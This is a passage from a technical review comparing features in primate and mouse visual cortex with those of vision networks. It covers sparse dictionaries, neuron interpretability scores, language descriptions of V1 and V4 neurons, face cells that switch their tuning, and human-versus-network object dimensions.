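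The analysis focused on recordings from V1 while mice watched striped patterns drift in one of eight directions at one of five rates. POYO+ identified both the direction and the rate about 45 per cent of the time. With the SAE in place, accuracy fell by about five percentage points but stayed far above chance, which is 12.5 per cent for direction and 20 per cent for rate.

The latents were more selective than the original units. The median latent responded to 40 per cent of the combinations of direction and rate, compared with 90 per cent for the median unit. Most latents were still broad, since a latent for a single direction at all five rates would respond to only 12.5 per cent of the combinations. Freeman and colleagues calculated this selectivity from POYO+'s predictions of the stimulus rather than the actual stimulus, so the figures describe the decoder's categories more directly than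 the mouse's.

Setting the latents associated with one direction to zero made POYO+ much worse at identifying that direction and hardly worse at the others. This held across twelve separately trained SAEs, which is encouraging because SAE latents can change a lot with the random seed.

The latents also contained information that POYO+ had not been trained to report. A simple classifier could use them to tell whether a recording came from SST or VIP neurons, two types of inhibitory neuron. Removing the latents associated with SST neurons reduced the accuracy for SST from 0.73 to 0.56 and left the accuracy for VIP unchanged. Some drop was expected because the researchers had chosen these latents for their weight in such a classifier, so the unchanged accuracy for VIP is better evidence that the latents were specific. Accuracy for SST did not fall further partly because other latents carried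 information about both cell types, which the SAE had not fully separated.

These interventions identify what the decoder relies on. The brain areas that receive signals from V1 may use the same activity differently, and testing that would require switching off neurons in the mouse.

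## Whether single neurons in visual cortex stand for single concepts

Electrode recordings in monkeys can show whether a single neuron responds to one concept or to several, but fMRI can't, because each voxel contains many neurons. If each cortical neuron responds to one concept, researchers comparing a brain with a network need an SAE only for the network. If cortical neurons mix features, as CLIP's do, researchers may have to separate the features in both the brain and the network.

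### Directions that look clearer than neurons

In 2023, Klindt and colleagues proposed an automatic measure of how easy a unit is to interpret. Their interpretability index is the average similarity between the five images that excite the unit most. Unlike Pach and colleagues' later monosemanticity score, it does not use the unit's weaker responses. The unit can be a single neuron or a direction, meaning a weighted sum of neurons. They mainly measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activity that two images evoke in several layers of a trained image network.

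Klindt and colleagues checked LPIPS against human judgment using data from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, which contains more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine vision models. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that excited it least, then chose which of two new images would also excite it strongly. Klindt and colleagues automated this choice by picking the new image that was closest to any of the nine strong ones according to LPIPS. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, agreement with people reached at most 0.71. Agreement was highest in the early layers of a ResNet50, so they limited their network analysis to an early layer with 256 neurons. The measure is therefore least reliable for the complex features expected in IT, where they later applied it.

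They then searched this layer for directions with a higher index than its neurons. The best method was K-means clustering, which groups images that evoke similar patterns of activity and uses each group's average pattern as a direction. The images that activated these directions most strongly looked more alike than those for the neurons. K-means averaged −0.0159 on the index, where higher is better, compared with −0.0188 for the best version of a simple SAE. The units are arbitrary, so these figures can be used to rank the methods but not to judge how much clearer a person would find the images. In an automated version of the human task, the directions outperformed neurons most when similarity was judged by colour and least when it was judged by category.

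Adding the activity of just two neurons also sometimes raised the index. For each pair, Klindt and colleagues subtracted the better neuron's index from the index of the summed activity. The difference was negative for most pairs but positive for a good fraction of them. With 32,640 possible pairs in the layer, some would improve by chance.

Klindt and colleagues ran the same analysis on three sets of brain data. The first has responses from 449 recording sites in monkey IT to 1,379 pictures of faces and objects. The second has responses from 159 neurons in AM, a face-selective area of monkey cortex, to 2,100 pictures of faces. The third is NSD, whose units are voxels. The directions were easier to interpret than the individual units in all three. In IT, the clusters included faces, keyboard keys and round objects. Klindt and colleagues describe the gain in interpretability in IT as at least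 as large as in the network. They show the gains in graphs and don't give a single effect size.

The AM result complicates an earlier interpretation of the same recordings. In 2021, Higgins and colleagues compared AM neurons with 400 networks trained to describe faces by a few independent factors, and concluded that individual neurons encode such factors. But Klindt and colleagues found that clusters involving many neurons matched the factors even better than individual neurons did.

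### What else could make a direction clearer

Klindt and colleagues conclude that the brain might use superposition, but when they repeated the network analysis on untrained models, the directions were again easier to interpret than the neurons. An untrained network hasn't learned any features to pack together, so this gap isn't evidence of superposition by itself. It may arise because a direction combines activity from the whole layer, so two images that score highly on it evoke similar activity across many neurons. Images that excite the same neuron may have nothing else in common.

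Recordings from the brain are also noisy, and combining neurons reduces noise. Suppose ten neurons respond to the same single feature, but half of the variance in each neuron's responses is independent random noise. One neuron's responses correlate with the feature at 0.71, while the average of all ten correlates with it at 0.95. The average will have more coherent top images than any single neuron, even though no neuron mixes features. Noise could also explain why the clusters matched the networks' factors better, and why the NSD clusters carried over between people and between scanning sessions better than single voxels did. Researchers could test this by showing each image many more times. If noise is the cause, the advantage of combinations over single neurons should shrink as each neuron's average response becomes more reliable.

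Klindt has since worked on better measures with Zimmermann and Brendel. Their paper *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* presents one that correlates well with existing human ratings. Another version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, describes a further test with human participants and an analysis of more than 70 million units from 835 vision models.

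None of these scores measures whether different units stand for different concepts. A method could return 256 directions with coherent images that all show faces, and its average score would be excellent. *AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) proposes two tests. The first is an odd-one-out task that measures the consistency of the images that activate a unit most strongly. The second extends the task to estimate how many distinct concepts a set of units covers. Models trained to imitate human similarity judgments replace human participants, so the tests need no verbal descriptions and could also be used on biological data. The conference abstract gives no results, so it is too early to say whether these tests would change the conclusions about cortex.

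### Describing neurons in words

The case that single neurons are interpretable comes from searching far more widely than earlier studies for the images that excite them. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) tried to describe individual neurons in macaque V1 and V4 in ordinary language. They argue that earlier studies may have underestimated how interpretable neurons are because a monkey can only look at a few thousand pictures, which may not include the ones a neuron prefers.

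To get around this limit, the researchers used digital twins, which are networks trained to predict the responses of recorded neurons. Each twin has a core that turns an image into features and a separate read-out for every neuron. For V4, they used an unchanged ResNet50 as the core and fitted only the read-outs to the recordings. For V1, the core was the first layer of another image network, and they trained it as well as the read-outs. They kept neurons whose average responses to new images correlated with the predictions at more than 0.4, which left 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4.

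For each neuron, they ran 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the twin and selected the 15 with the highest predicted responses and the 15 with the lowest. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote detailed captions for these photographs and condensed each set into a short description. For one V4 neuron, it described a prominent, high-contrast feature resembling an eye. For V1 neurons, it described edges of particular orientations and patterns of particular fineness, although the prompt contained no neuroscience. Decades of recordings have established that V1 neurons respond to these features, which makes the V1 descriptions a useful check.

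Gemini then turned each description into several prompts for an image generator. The researchers shifted, rotated and resized the pictures to suit the neuron, and used the twin to predict how the neuron would respond. A description passed if the best picture pushed the predicted response far enough into the upper or lower end of the neuron's responses to photographs. As a baseline, they adjusted random photographs in the same way.

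| Area and effect | Neurons tested | Threshold, as a percentile of responses to photographs | Passed with generated pictures | Passed with random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, activation | 205 | Above 95th | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, activation | 205 | Above 99th | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppression | 166 | Below 5th | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, activation | 438 | Above 95th | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, activation | 438 | Above 99th | 80.6% | 0.7% |
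| V1, suppression | 343 | Below 5th | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The neurons tested for suppression respond to many photographs to some degree, since neurons that stay almost silent for most pictures have little activity to suppress. Suppression was much harder to describe in V1 than in V4. Lad and colleagues suggest that the pictures that suppress a V1 neuron may be too varied for a single description, or that language and image generators are too imprecise about the orientation and fineness of patterns.

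#### How far the test reaches

All the results in the table are predictions, because no monkey saw the generated pictures, although Lad and colleagues point out that other researchers have confirmed the predictions of similar twins in living animals. The V4 figures cover only the 52 per cent of recorded neurons that the twin predicted well enough, so the 197 neurons that passed the activation test at the 95th percentile are about half of those recorded. Neurons with more complicated responses may be harder to predict. If so, excluding them would make V4 look easier to describe than it is.

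The V4 twin builds every neuron out of ResNet50's features, so it can make the same kind of mistake as the encoding model that confuses outstretched arms with frisbees. Lad and colleagues raise a broader version of this problem. They searched for images in ImageNet, and the models that wrote the captions, generated the pictures and formed the core of the V4 twin all learned from similar photographs. A feature common in those photographs will be easy for the models to caption, draw and predict, whether or not the neuron responds to it. Random photographs do much worse in the same twin, so the models' shared biases can't explain the whole result. Images unlike the training photographs, such as paintings or scientific images, would be a better test.

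The thresholds are also lenient compared with the images used to write the descriptions. About 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs lie above a neuron's 95th percentile, but its description is based on only 15. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that a picture can pass without exciting the neuron as strongly as those 15 do. Random photographs are also a weak baseline, because neurons in the same area share many preferences, so a picture that strongly excites one often excites others. Testing each neuron with pictures generated for a different neuron would show how much of the success depends on having the right description.

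### What a successful description leaves out

A description can pass this test and still miss half of what a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second for cats, 15 times for cars and fewer than 5 times for anything else. The 15 photographs that excite it most all show cats, so the description mentions only cats, and generated images of cats excite the neuron strongly. The procedure would miss the neuron's response to cars. To find it, researchers would have to count how many photographs from the whole upper range of the neuron's responses fit the description. Klindt and colleagues did something similar when they repeated their automated task with images that excited a unit less strongly.

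Even a complete description of what a neuron prefers may contain more than one concept. Lad and colleagues report that many V4 neurons prefer a combination of form, colour and texture, such as a round, glossy shape with a bright highlight on an organic surface. A single sentence can list many properties, so having a short description doesn't make a neuron monosemantic.

| Picture | Neuron that adds | Neuron that needs both |
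|---|---|---|
| Grey square | 0 | 0 |
| Grey disc | 5 | 0 |
| Red square | 5 | 0 |
| Red disc | 10 | 10 |

The same picture excites both neurons most, and both would get the description "red disc". The first neuron mixes redness and roundness, which other neurons may also carry, so an SAE trained on the population could separate them. The second responds to the combination, which is arguably a feature of its own. This second neuron has mixed selectivity, but an SAE would have nothing to separate. The 15 strongest photographs can't distinguish the two neurons, but pictures that vary one property at a time would.

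Lad and colleagues also checked how much information their descriptions preserve about the population. They calculated how similar each pair of neurons was, first from the population's responses to each neuron's strongest images and then from the texts. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.36 in V4 and 0.23 in V1. Using the images themselves instead of the texts raised the correlations to 0.52 in V4 and 0.62 in V1. All four correlations were far above chance, so neurons with similar responses tend to get similar descriptions, but the texts omit much of what distinguishes one neuron from another, especially in V1.

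### Neurons with a feature they like and one they dislike

Lad and colleagues wrote two descriptions for most neurons because of an earlier discovery in the same recordings. Many neurons in V1 and V4 fire at a moderate rate even when a monkey looks at a plain grey screen. One feature raises this rate and a different feature lowers it, a pattern its discoverers call dual-feature selectivity. In the set Lad and colleagues used, 166 of the 205 V4 neurons and 343 of the 438 V1 neurons responded broadly enough to test for this pattern. The cut-off for breadth is a matter of convenience, because neurons range continuously from very selective to very broad.

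The weakest images for these neurons were as coherent as the strongest. Using DreamSim, a model trained to match human similarity judgments, the researchers found that a neuron's ten weakest images were much more alike than randomly chosen ones. If suppression were only the absence of the preferred feature, the weakest images would probably be unrelated. Simulated textbook V1 cells didn't produce this pattern. Simulated simple cells, which respond to an edge at an exact position, were least active for an edge of the same orientation shifted sideways. Simulated complex cells, which tolerate such shifts, had no coherent set of weakest images.

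Recorded responses provide some support for the predictions about suppression. For each neuron, the researchers checked the recorded response to the test photograph with the lowest predicted response. In broadly responding neurons, this photograph usually lowered activity below the resting rate. In very selective neurons, the response to it could fall almost anywhere in the recorded range, because most photographs left the neuron close to rest. The researchers also found coherent strongest and weakest images in three visual areas of the mouse.

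But two features don't fully describe a neuron. For V4, the researchers predicted the twin's responses to about 200,000 computer-generated scenes from each scene's similarity to the neuron's strongest and weakest image. These predictions explained 23 per cent of the variance on average for broadly responding neurons, compared with 4 per cent when they used two random images instead. Replacing either image alone also made the predictions worse, so both features contribute. Some of the remaining 77 per cent may come from flaws in DreamSim as a measure of what V4 represents, and some from other features.

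Whether such a neuron mixes two concepts depends on how the features that excite it relate to those that suppress it. If bright images excite it and dark ones suppress it, its firing rate could simply track brightness. The researchers saw no consistent opposition of this kind, but they judged by eye and have not yet measured the relationship. If the features are independent, the neuron mixes two concepts. Suppose it fires at 10 + 8z₁ − 8z₂ spikes per second, where z₁ is the strength of a curved contour and z₂ is the strength of a green texture. A picture with both at full strength then evokes 10 spikes per second, as does a grey screen, so this neuron's firing rate alone doesn't distinguish them.

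An SAE can represent this neuron because its dictionary directions can have negative entries, even though its latents can't be negative. The neuron would have an entry of 8 in the direction for curves and −8 in the direction for green texture. NMF allows no negative weights, so it could not describe the suppression this way. In a one-to-one comparison, a latent for curves would match the neuron only partly, as it would any other mixed neuron.

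In the recordings, features that excited one neuron often suppressed another. A voxel that contains both neurons may show little net response to a feature that strongly affects each of them. This is another reason a weak match between a latent and a voxel doesn't show that the brain lacks the feature.

The recordings suggest that researchers shouldn't assume each neuron corresponds to one of the brain's features. They don't show that V4 uses superposition, because a few hundred cells are too few to reveal whether the whole area represents more features than it has neurons.

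### Face cells that change their tuning

Every comparison so far has assumed that a neuron's relationship to a feature stays the same while the animal looks at a picture. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* that this relationship can reverse within a fraction of a second. Senior author Doris Tsao had believed that inferotemporal neurons have fixed tuning, according to Caltech's *Fixed or Flexible?*.

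The researchers recorded from cells in two face-selective areas, ML and AM, in three macaques. The monkeys saw 1,525 photographs of faces and 1,392 of other objects, each for 150 milliseconds. The researchers described each picture by 60 dimensions of the activity it produced in a late layer of AlexNet. For each cell, they used regression to find the direction in this space along which its response increased, once using only objects and once using only faces.

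A cell with fixed tuning should have about the same direction for faces and objects. For objects, most cells' directions pointed towards the part of the space where faces lie, as expected of face-detecting cells. For faces, the directions varied widely. In ML, cells' weights on the most important dimension correlated at only 0.16 between faces and objects. AlexNet's units, which have one fixed direction by construction, had similar directions for faces and objects in the same analysis, so the difference in the cells doesn't come from faces being a narrow class of images.

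Dividing the responses into 20-millisecond windows revealed the cause. Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, cells in ML had similar directions for faces and for objects. At around 100 milliseconds, the direction for faces reversed along the two most important dimensions in 62 per cent of ML cells. The cells changed together, in less than 20 milliseconds, and became sensitive to finer differences between faces. In AM, the direction reversed in 57 per cent of cells, somewhat later. When the monkeys looked at objects, the direction stayed the same.

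Shi and colleagues interpret the change as a switch from detecting that a face is present to telling faces apart. As evidence, they report that they could reconstruct a face's identity better from the later responses than from the earlier ones. Johannes Fahrenfort, a psychologist who was not involved, says in The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) that the switch could also reflect a change in how the brain organises the image or in conscious experience. Shi and colleagues argue that local circuits produce the switch in ML, because AM switches later and so is unlikely to trigger it. Tsao told The Transmitter that early findings favour this explanation but that her team doesn't yet have conclusive evidence.

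The reversal can mislead any analysis that averages over time. Suppose a cell's response to a face rises by 4 spikes per second for each unit of roundness in the first half of the response and falls by 4 in the second half. The average shows no effect of roundness, although the cell is sensitive to it throughout. If the two halves favour unrelated features, the average will make the cell look mixed even if it responds to one feature at a time. This may have affected Klindt and colleagues' analysis of the AM recordings, since they used a single response per neuron and image. fMRI can't show the switch directly, because blood flow changes over seconds.

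A sparse dictionary has the same limitation, because it gives each latent one fixed direction across the neurons. Researchers could make it more flexible by treating every neuron in every time window as a separate entry. With 300 neurons and five windows, each direction would have 1,500 entries, and a latent for roundness could excite a cell early and suppress it later. But the reversal happens only for faces, so the latent would need one time course for a face and another for a clock, which a fixed direction doesn't allow. The dictionary would need separate latents for round faces and round objects, and a researcher counting latents would conclude that the brain has two features when it may have one that it uses in two ways.

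The same problem affects comparisons with networks. CLIP and DINOv2 process a photograph in a single pass, so each of their units has one response to it. A latent that matches a face cell's early response may have the opposite relationship to its later one, and the alignment score will depend on which time window the researcher includes. Scoring each time window separately would at least show when a network's features resemble the brain's.

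## Where sparse object dimensions of people and networks differ

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) compared people and a network one dimension at a time, because a single score doesn't show where the two differ. They gave both the same task with pictures of objects, derived a short list of dimensions from each set of answers, and compared the lists. The human data are choices rather than brain recordings, so a difference between the lists doesn't necessarily mean that the network differs from visual cortex.

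### From choices to dimensions

In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Two objects count as similar if people tend to pick the third, whatever it is. Mahner and colleagues used 4.7 million choices that Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) published in *THINGS-data*. The choices cover 1,854 objects, with one photograph of each.

The network was VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 that neuroscientists often use. It can't follow instructions, so the researchers calculated its choices from the activity of the 4,096 neurons in its penultimate layer. For each set of three images, they took the dot product of every pair's activity and chose the image outside the highest-scoring pair as the odd one out. They did this for 20 million sets drawn from 24,102 photographs of the same objects.

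They then used a method called VICE to give each object a list of weights, one per dimension, that predicts the choices. If yᵢ is the list for object i, the probability that i and j stay together and k is the odd one out is

p = exp(yᵢ·yⱼ) ÷ [exp(yᵢ·yⱼ) + exp(yᵢ·yₖ) + exp(yⱼ·yₖ)]

In this invented example, a person and a network have the same two dimensions but weight them differently.

| Object | Person: food | Person: round and yellow | Network: food | Network: round and yellow |
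|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Carrot | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tennis ball | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

For the person, the dot product is 2.25 for lemon and carrot, 0.25 for lemon and tennis ball, and 0 for carrot and tennis ball. The formula gives a probability of 0.81 that the tennis ball is the odd one out. For the network, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.81 that the carrot is the odd one out.

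Like NMF, VICE doesn't allow negative weights. It also favours weights near zero, because an object usually has only a few notable properties. It starts with 150 dimensions and drops any on which too few objects have weights reliably above zero. Mahner and colleagues ran it from 32 random starting points and kept the most reproducible result, which had 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16. The human dimensions captured 83 per cent of the variance in similarity between objects, which was 91 per cent of the maximum possible given the noise in people's choices. The network's dimensions captured 84 per cent of the variance.

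Unlike SAE latents, these dimensions come from choices alone, so the method works equally well for a person whose neurons nobody has recorded.

### Meaning in people, appearance in networks

Two members of the laboratory classified each dimension from its top images, without knowing which system it came from. They called it semantic if the images shared a meaning, such as food, and visual if they shared an appearance, such as being round or green. The other two labels were mixed and unclear. The two agreed 82 per cent of the time, and a third rater settled the rest.

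Semantic dimensions clearly dominated in people, who had few mixed ones, while visual and mixed dimensions dominated in VGG-16. Mahner and colleagues show these shares in a graph and give percentages only for the unclear dimensions, which made up 7.4 per cent of the dimensions in people (5 of 68) and 8.6 per cent in VGG-16 (6 of 70). Four other networks, including CLIP, also relied more on visual and mixed dimensions than people did. CLIP's visual bias was smaller, but it remained even though CLIP learned from captions.

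An automated check supports the visual bias less than the main text of Mahner and colleagues' 2024 preprint suggests. The researchers predicted each dimension from vectors for the objects' names, learned from text alone. These predictions separated visual from semantic dimensions well, with up to 90 per cent balanced accuracy for the human ones, so the individual labels seem sound. The main text cites the check as confirming the visual bias, but the supplement reports "a very similar semantic bias across humans and neural networks". The check also left out mixed dimensions, which account for part of the reported difference.

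To find out which dimensions determined the choices, the researchers removed one at a time and recalculated the choice probabilities for ten million sets of three images. Semantic dimensions mattered most for people, and visual and mixed ones for VGG-16. In a sizeable share of cases, people and the network made the same choice because of different dimensions. For example, a person might reject a hammer shown with an orange and an apple because the fruits are both food, while a network might reject it because the fruits are both round.

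### A shared food dimension and a doubtful animal dimension

Across all pairs of objects, the similarities derived from the human and network dimensions correlated at 0.55. Mahner and colleagues then looked for the network dimension that best matched each human one. A few pairs correlated at up to 0.80, and the rest were progressively worse. Reaching 95 per cent of the shared variance took 40 of the network's dimensions, so a handful of good matches can't explain the overall similarity. (The 95 per cent presumably refers to the variance that the network can explain, since a correlation of 0.55 corresponds to only 30 per cent of the total.)

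Food is plausibly a dimension that people and networks really share. People labelled one of VGG-16's dimensions as food-related, and *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) had already found that networks represent food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects.

The animal dimensions of people and the network differ on some images, although they look like a match at first. The human dimension consistently represented animals, including some to which the network gave very low values. The network's dimension was also high for natural objects, cages and mesh. It may respond to cages and mesh because animals often appear behind wire in photographs, or because fur and mesh share a fine repeated texture. Similarly, the network's string dimension included thin, curved things that were not string-like.

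These examples show what kind of error occurs, but not how often. Two dimensions that correlate at 0.80 still leave 36 per cent of each other's variance unexplained, and the most extreme disagreements will usually look striking. Counting the animal images among the hundred that score highest on the network's dimension would better show how impure it is.

The network's dimensions had passed three other checks. For these, Mahner and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted each dimension from the penultimate layer's activity, so that they could calculate its value for new images. R² was above 75 per cent for every dimension.

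- Heatmaps showed that each dimension depended on sensible parts of the image.
- An image generator, StyleGAN-XL, produced pictures that maximised a chosen dimension. The researchers started from the best of 100,000 random pictures and adjusted them step by step, and the results fitted the labels people had given.
- Editing photographs changed the expected dimensions in most cases. The edits included turning a white toilet black, making bottles more curved and replacing the background behind a manhole.

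All three checks can confirm that animals raise the value of the animal dimension, but they are poor at revealing that cages also raise it or that some animals don't. The comparison with people revealed both, because the human dimension provided an independent list of which objects belonged.

### Could the task, the layer or the photographs explain the difference?

The network's choices depend on how the researchers calculated them. In a plain dot product, whatever drives the layer's neurons most strongly has the most influence, while a person can decide what to pay attention to. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues found that a linear transformation of a network's activity, learned from one set of human judgments, brought the network much closer to human judgments in two other datasets. Such a transformation can rescale or recombine the information in the activity but can't add information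 about the images. Part of the gap must therefore come from how heavily features are weighted, as with the lemon and the tennis ball, rather than from missing features. In the Max Planck Society's *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way*, Florian Mahner says that AI often uses "fundamentally different strategies", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

The wording of the human task seems to matter little. In a test reported in their supplement, Mahner and colleagues asked one group to judge 300 sets of images while focusing on the object and another to do so while focusing on the whole image. The two groups' answers correlated at 0.872, about as highly as the data allowed. But both groups could still judge by meaning. Asking people to compare only appearance, or showing the images too briefly for much reflection, would be a stricter test of whether the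 visual bias comes from the network or from the comparison.

The choice of layer can't easily explain the bias either. Earlier layers of VGG-16 were even more visual, and the penultimate layer resembled human judgments most closely of the four layers the researchers compared.

The comparison is weaker because people judged one photograph per object, while the network's dimensions come from thirteen per object. The larger set varies more in colour, viewpoint and background, so there is more for a visual dimension to capture. Fitting both embeddings to the same 1,854 photographs would remove this difference. The objects also all have familiar names, which may encourage people to sort them by kind.

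Superposition could also produce a dimension that mixes animals with mesh. Overlapping directions would raise the dot product between animal and mesh images, and VICE might then group them. Running the same task on SAE latents instead of neurons would help distinguish a real difference in features from a side effect of superposition.

### The human dimensions in visual cortex

Choices and brain activity are different kinds of evidence. A person who groups a lemon with a carrot uses memory and knowledge as well as vision, and visual cortex may represent details the person ignores when choosing. In *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, Contier, Baker and Hebart (2024) tested whether dimensions derived from people's choices also predict fMRI responses. They used 66 dimensions from an earlier analysis of the same task and estimated how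 strongly each one affected each voxel.

The dimensions predicted responses better than object categories did. Voxels in much of visual cortex responded to many dimensions, while those in patches selective for faces, places and other categories responded to only a few. Contier and colleagues therefore treat category selectivity as a special case of a more general pattern, rather than as the main organising principle of visual cortex.

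This establishes that visual cortex contains information related to what people use in their choices, but not that the choices depend on those voxels or that cortex uses these particular dimensions. A dimension can rank animals by how typical they are, while a category label treats them all alike, so the dimension could predict better simply because it is more detailed. As in any fMRI study, a voxel with mixed responses needn't contain neurons with mixed responses.

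Visual cortex may not share the human preference for meaning. Mahner and colleagues explicitly leave open whether people's rapid object recognition relies on a visual bias like the network's. If it does, VGG-16 could differ from human judgments while resembling the part of the brain it is supposed to model.

### Dimensions that many networks share

If each network learned its own idiosyncratic features, one would expect little reason for any of them to match the brain. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, tested whether the features that networks share with each other are also the ones they share with people. They used PCA to divide the activity of many networks into more than 200,000 perpendicular dimensions, and gave each dimension two scores for the 872 NSD photographs that all eight participants had seen:

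- Universality is the median correlation between the dimension and predictions of it from each of the other networks.
- Brain similarity is the average correlation between the dimension and predictions of it from each person's fMRI responses. This reverses the direction of an encoding model.

Most dimensions were near zero on both scores. A small group scored high on both, and almost none were similar to the brain without also being common among networks. The table shows how closely the two scores were related. Values in the last column are adjusted for PCA rank, because high-variance dimensions tend to be easier to predict from anything.

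| Networks compared | Correlation between the scores | After controlling for rank |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with different random seeds | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 with different architectures | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 trained on different tasks | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Rank explains a good part of the relationship but not all of it. The correlation is strongest in untrained networks, so it doesn't by itself show that networks have learned the brain's features. Chen and Bonner's better evidence is that the most universal dimensions of trained networks were much more similar to the brain than those of untrained networks. In a late layer of the networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most universal dimensions also grouped photographs by content, such as food, animals and sports. Similarities between photographs on these dimensions correlated at 0.37 with similarities between their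 captions, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions.

When Chen and Bonner reduced each trained network to its ten or even five most universal dimensions, its RSA score with visual cortex stayed about the same or rose slightly. The brain and the networks may still share more than five features, because RSA scores depend mainly on the dimensions with the most variance, and a PCA dimension can blend several features. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) reports that visual information in the brain spans thousands of dimensions that people share, and that methods limited to the strongest dimensions miss most of this information. The 68 dimensions of human choices likewise summarize only what one task reveals.

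#### Shared meaning and model-specific remainders

Chen and Bonner found that the shared dimensions in late layers concern meaning, which seems to conflict with the visual bias in VGG-16. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* helps explain how both can be true. For each of 162 networks, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) calculated the similarity of every pair among 22,248 object photographs and rebuilt the resulting table of similarities from 50 non-negative dimensions. They then paired dimensions one to one between every two networks and scored each dimension by how well it matched its partners, correcting for chance.

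The universality scores ranged from about 0 to 0.54. Online participants looked at the top images of 1,059 representative dimensions and found no interpretable theme in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal. Eighty per cent of the most universal dimensions were semantic or mixed. Yet the universal dimensions contributed no more to a network's similarities than the specific ones. A network can therefore share clear, meaningful dimensions with other networks and still group many objects in ways that people would not.

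The universal half of each network's dimensions also predicted recordings from monkey IT better than the specific half did. The universal half correctly predicted 42 per cent of human odd-one-out choices and the specific half 37 per cent, where guessing would give 33. The difference is statistically reliable, but neither half predicts people's choices well. Some of the contrast between the halves may reflect how stable the dimensions are, because dimensions that vary from one run of the decomposition to the next would also look specific to a network and predict little.

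The choice of layer and photographs seems less important here than in the comparison with VGG-16. The more universal dimensions were easier to interpret at three earlier depths too, and the ranking of networks by universality stayed similar (a correlation of 0.81) when the photographs showed objects in cluttered rooms. Mahner, Lam and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recover features in superposition.

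Networks can agree with each other and still differ from people. All five networks in the 2025 study shared a visual bias that set them apart from human judgments. Chen and Bonner illustrate the general point with an absurd example in which researchers train every network to count red pixels. That feature would be universal among the networks but have little relevance to the brain.

### Comparing two networks concept by concept

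A low match between two dimensions can mean that one system lacks a feature or that it spreads the feature over several dimensions. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) separates these cases with a method called RSVC. The method takes the images that either network assigns to a class, cuts them into patches, and divides each network's activity into ten non-negative concepts. It then uses regression to predict the strength of each concept in one network from all the neurons of the other, which can recover a feature that is spread over several dimensions.

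RSVC was tested on a deliberate difference between two networks. The first was trained on bird photographs in which a pink square appeared on 70 per cent of the pictures of common eiders, a kind of duck. For the second, the square appeared on half of all pictures, so it was useless for identifying birds. RSVC found a pink-square concept in the first network that could not be predicted from the second (similarity was about zero), while two other concepts matched well.

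In ordinary networks, most concepts had a similarity above 0.6, but some important ones were much harder to predict. For example, a small vision transformer could not reproduce a ResNet50's concept for hands lifting a barbell. The researchers found that the prediction was too high for patches showing weight plates and gym equipment and too low for patches showing people. Such patches can reveal differences that the top images don't show.

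Kondapaneni and colleagues also tested whether such differences affect a network's output. They replaced one concept's values with the other network's predictions of them and left the rest unchanged. Worse predictions changed the output more when the concept mattered to the classification, but even poor predictions had little effect when the concept was unimportant.

RSVC makes a concept look absent if the second network represents it nonlinearly, and the ten concepts describe some networks' activity less accurately than others'. Kondapaneni and colleagues compared only artificial networks, but the same procedure could predict a network's concepts from voxels. Noise in the scans would also lower the predictions, though it shouldn't make them consistently too high for cages and too low for animals.

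## Whether human-like models have clearer features

People and networks group images for partly different reasons, so training a network to judge images as people do might also give it features that people can understand. *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) calls this a common assumption with little direct evidence.

Three properties of a network are easy to confuse: whether it judges similarity as people do, whether its activity predicts brain responses, and whether its individual features make sense to people. A network can have some of these properties without the others. Rotating a network's activity, as Khosla and Williams did, wouldn't change its odd-one-out choices or how well it predicts voxels, even if nobody could interpret the blended neurons. An SAE trained on the rotated activity could learn rotated copies of the same dictionary directions,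 so its latents could stay as clear as before. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether human-like networks tend to have clearer latents.

Predicting brain responses also doesn't show that a network computes the way the brain does. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) argues that claims of computational similarity may need stronger evidence than the usual alignment scores.

### Bigger networks and more human-like decisions

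In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Two were trained on 400 million images rather than about one million. For each network, at least 63 people did the two-choice task that Klindt and colleagues automated. Participants judged pairs of new images using the images that most strongly and most weakly activated each of 84 randomly chosen neurons or channels.

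People chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time for all nine networks, where guessing would give 50. Neither size nor more training data helped, and no newer network beat GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Networks whose classifications agreed more with people's were no easier to understand. The 80 per cent overstates how easy the networks are to understand, because the new images were the most extreme ones available. When the researchers chose them from the 99th percentile of a neuron's activity instead, accuracy dropped sharply in both networks they tested. Using an automated score, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* later found that more accurate classifiers tend to have less interpretable neurons.

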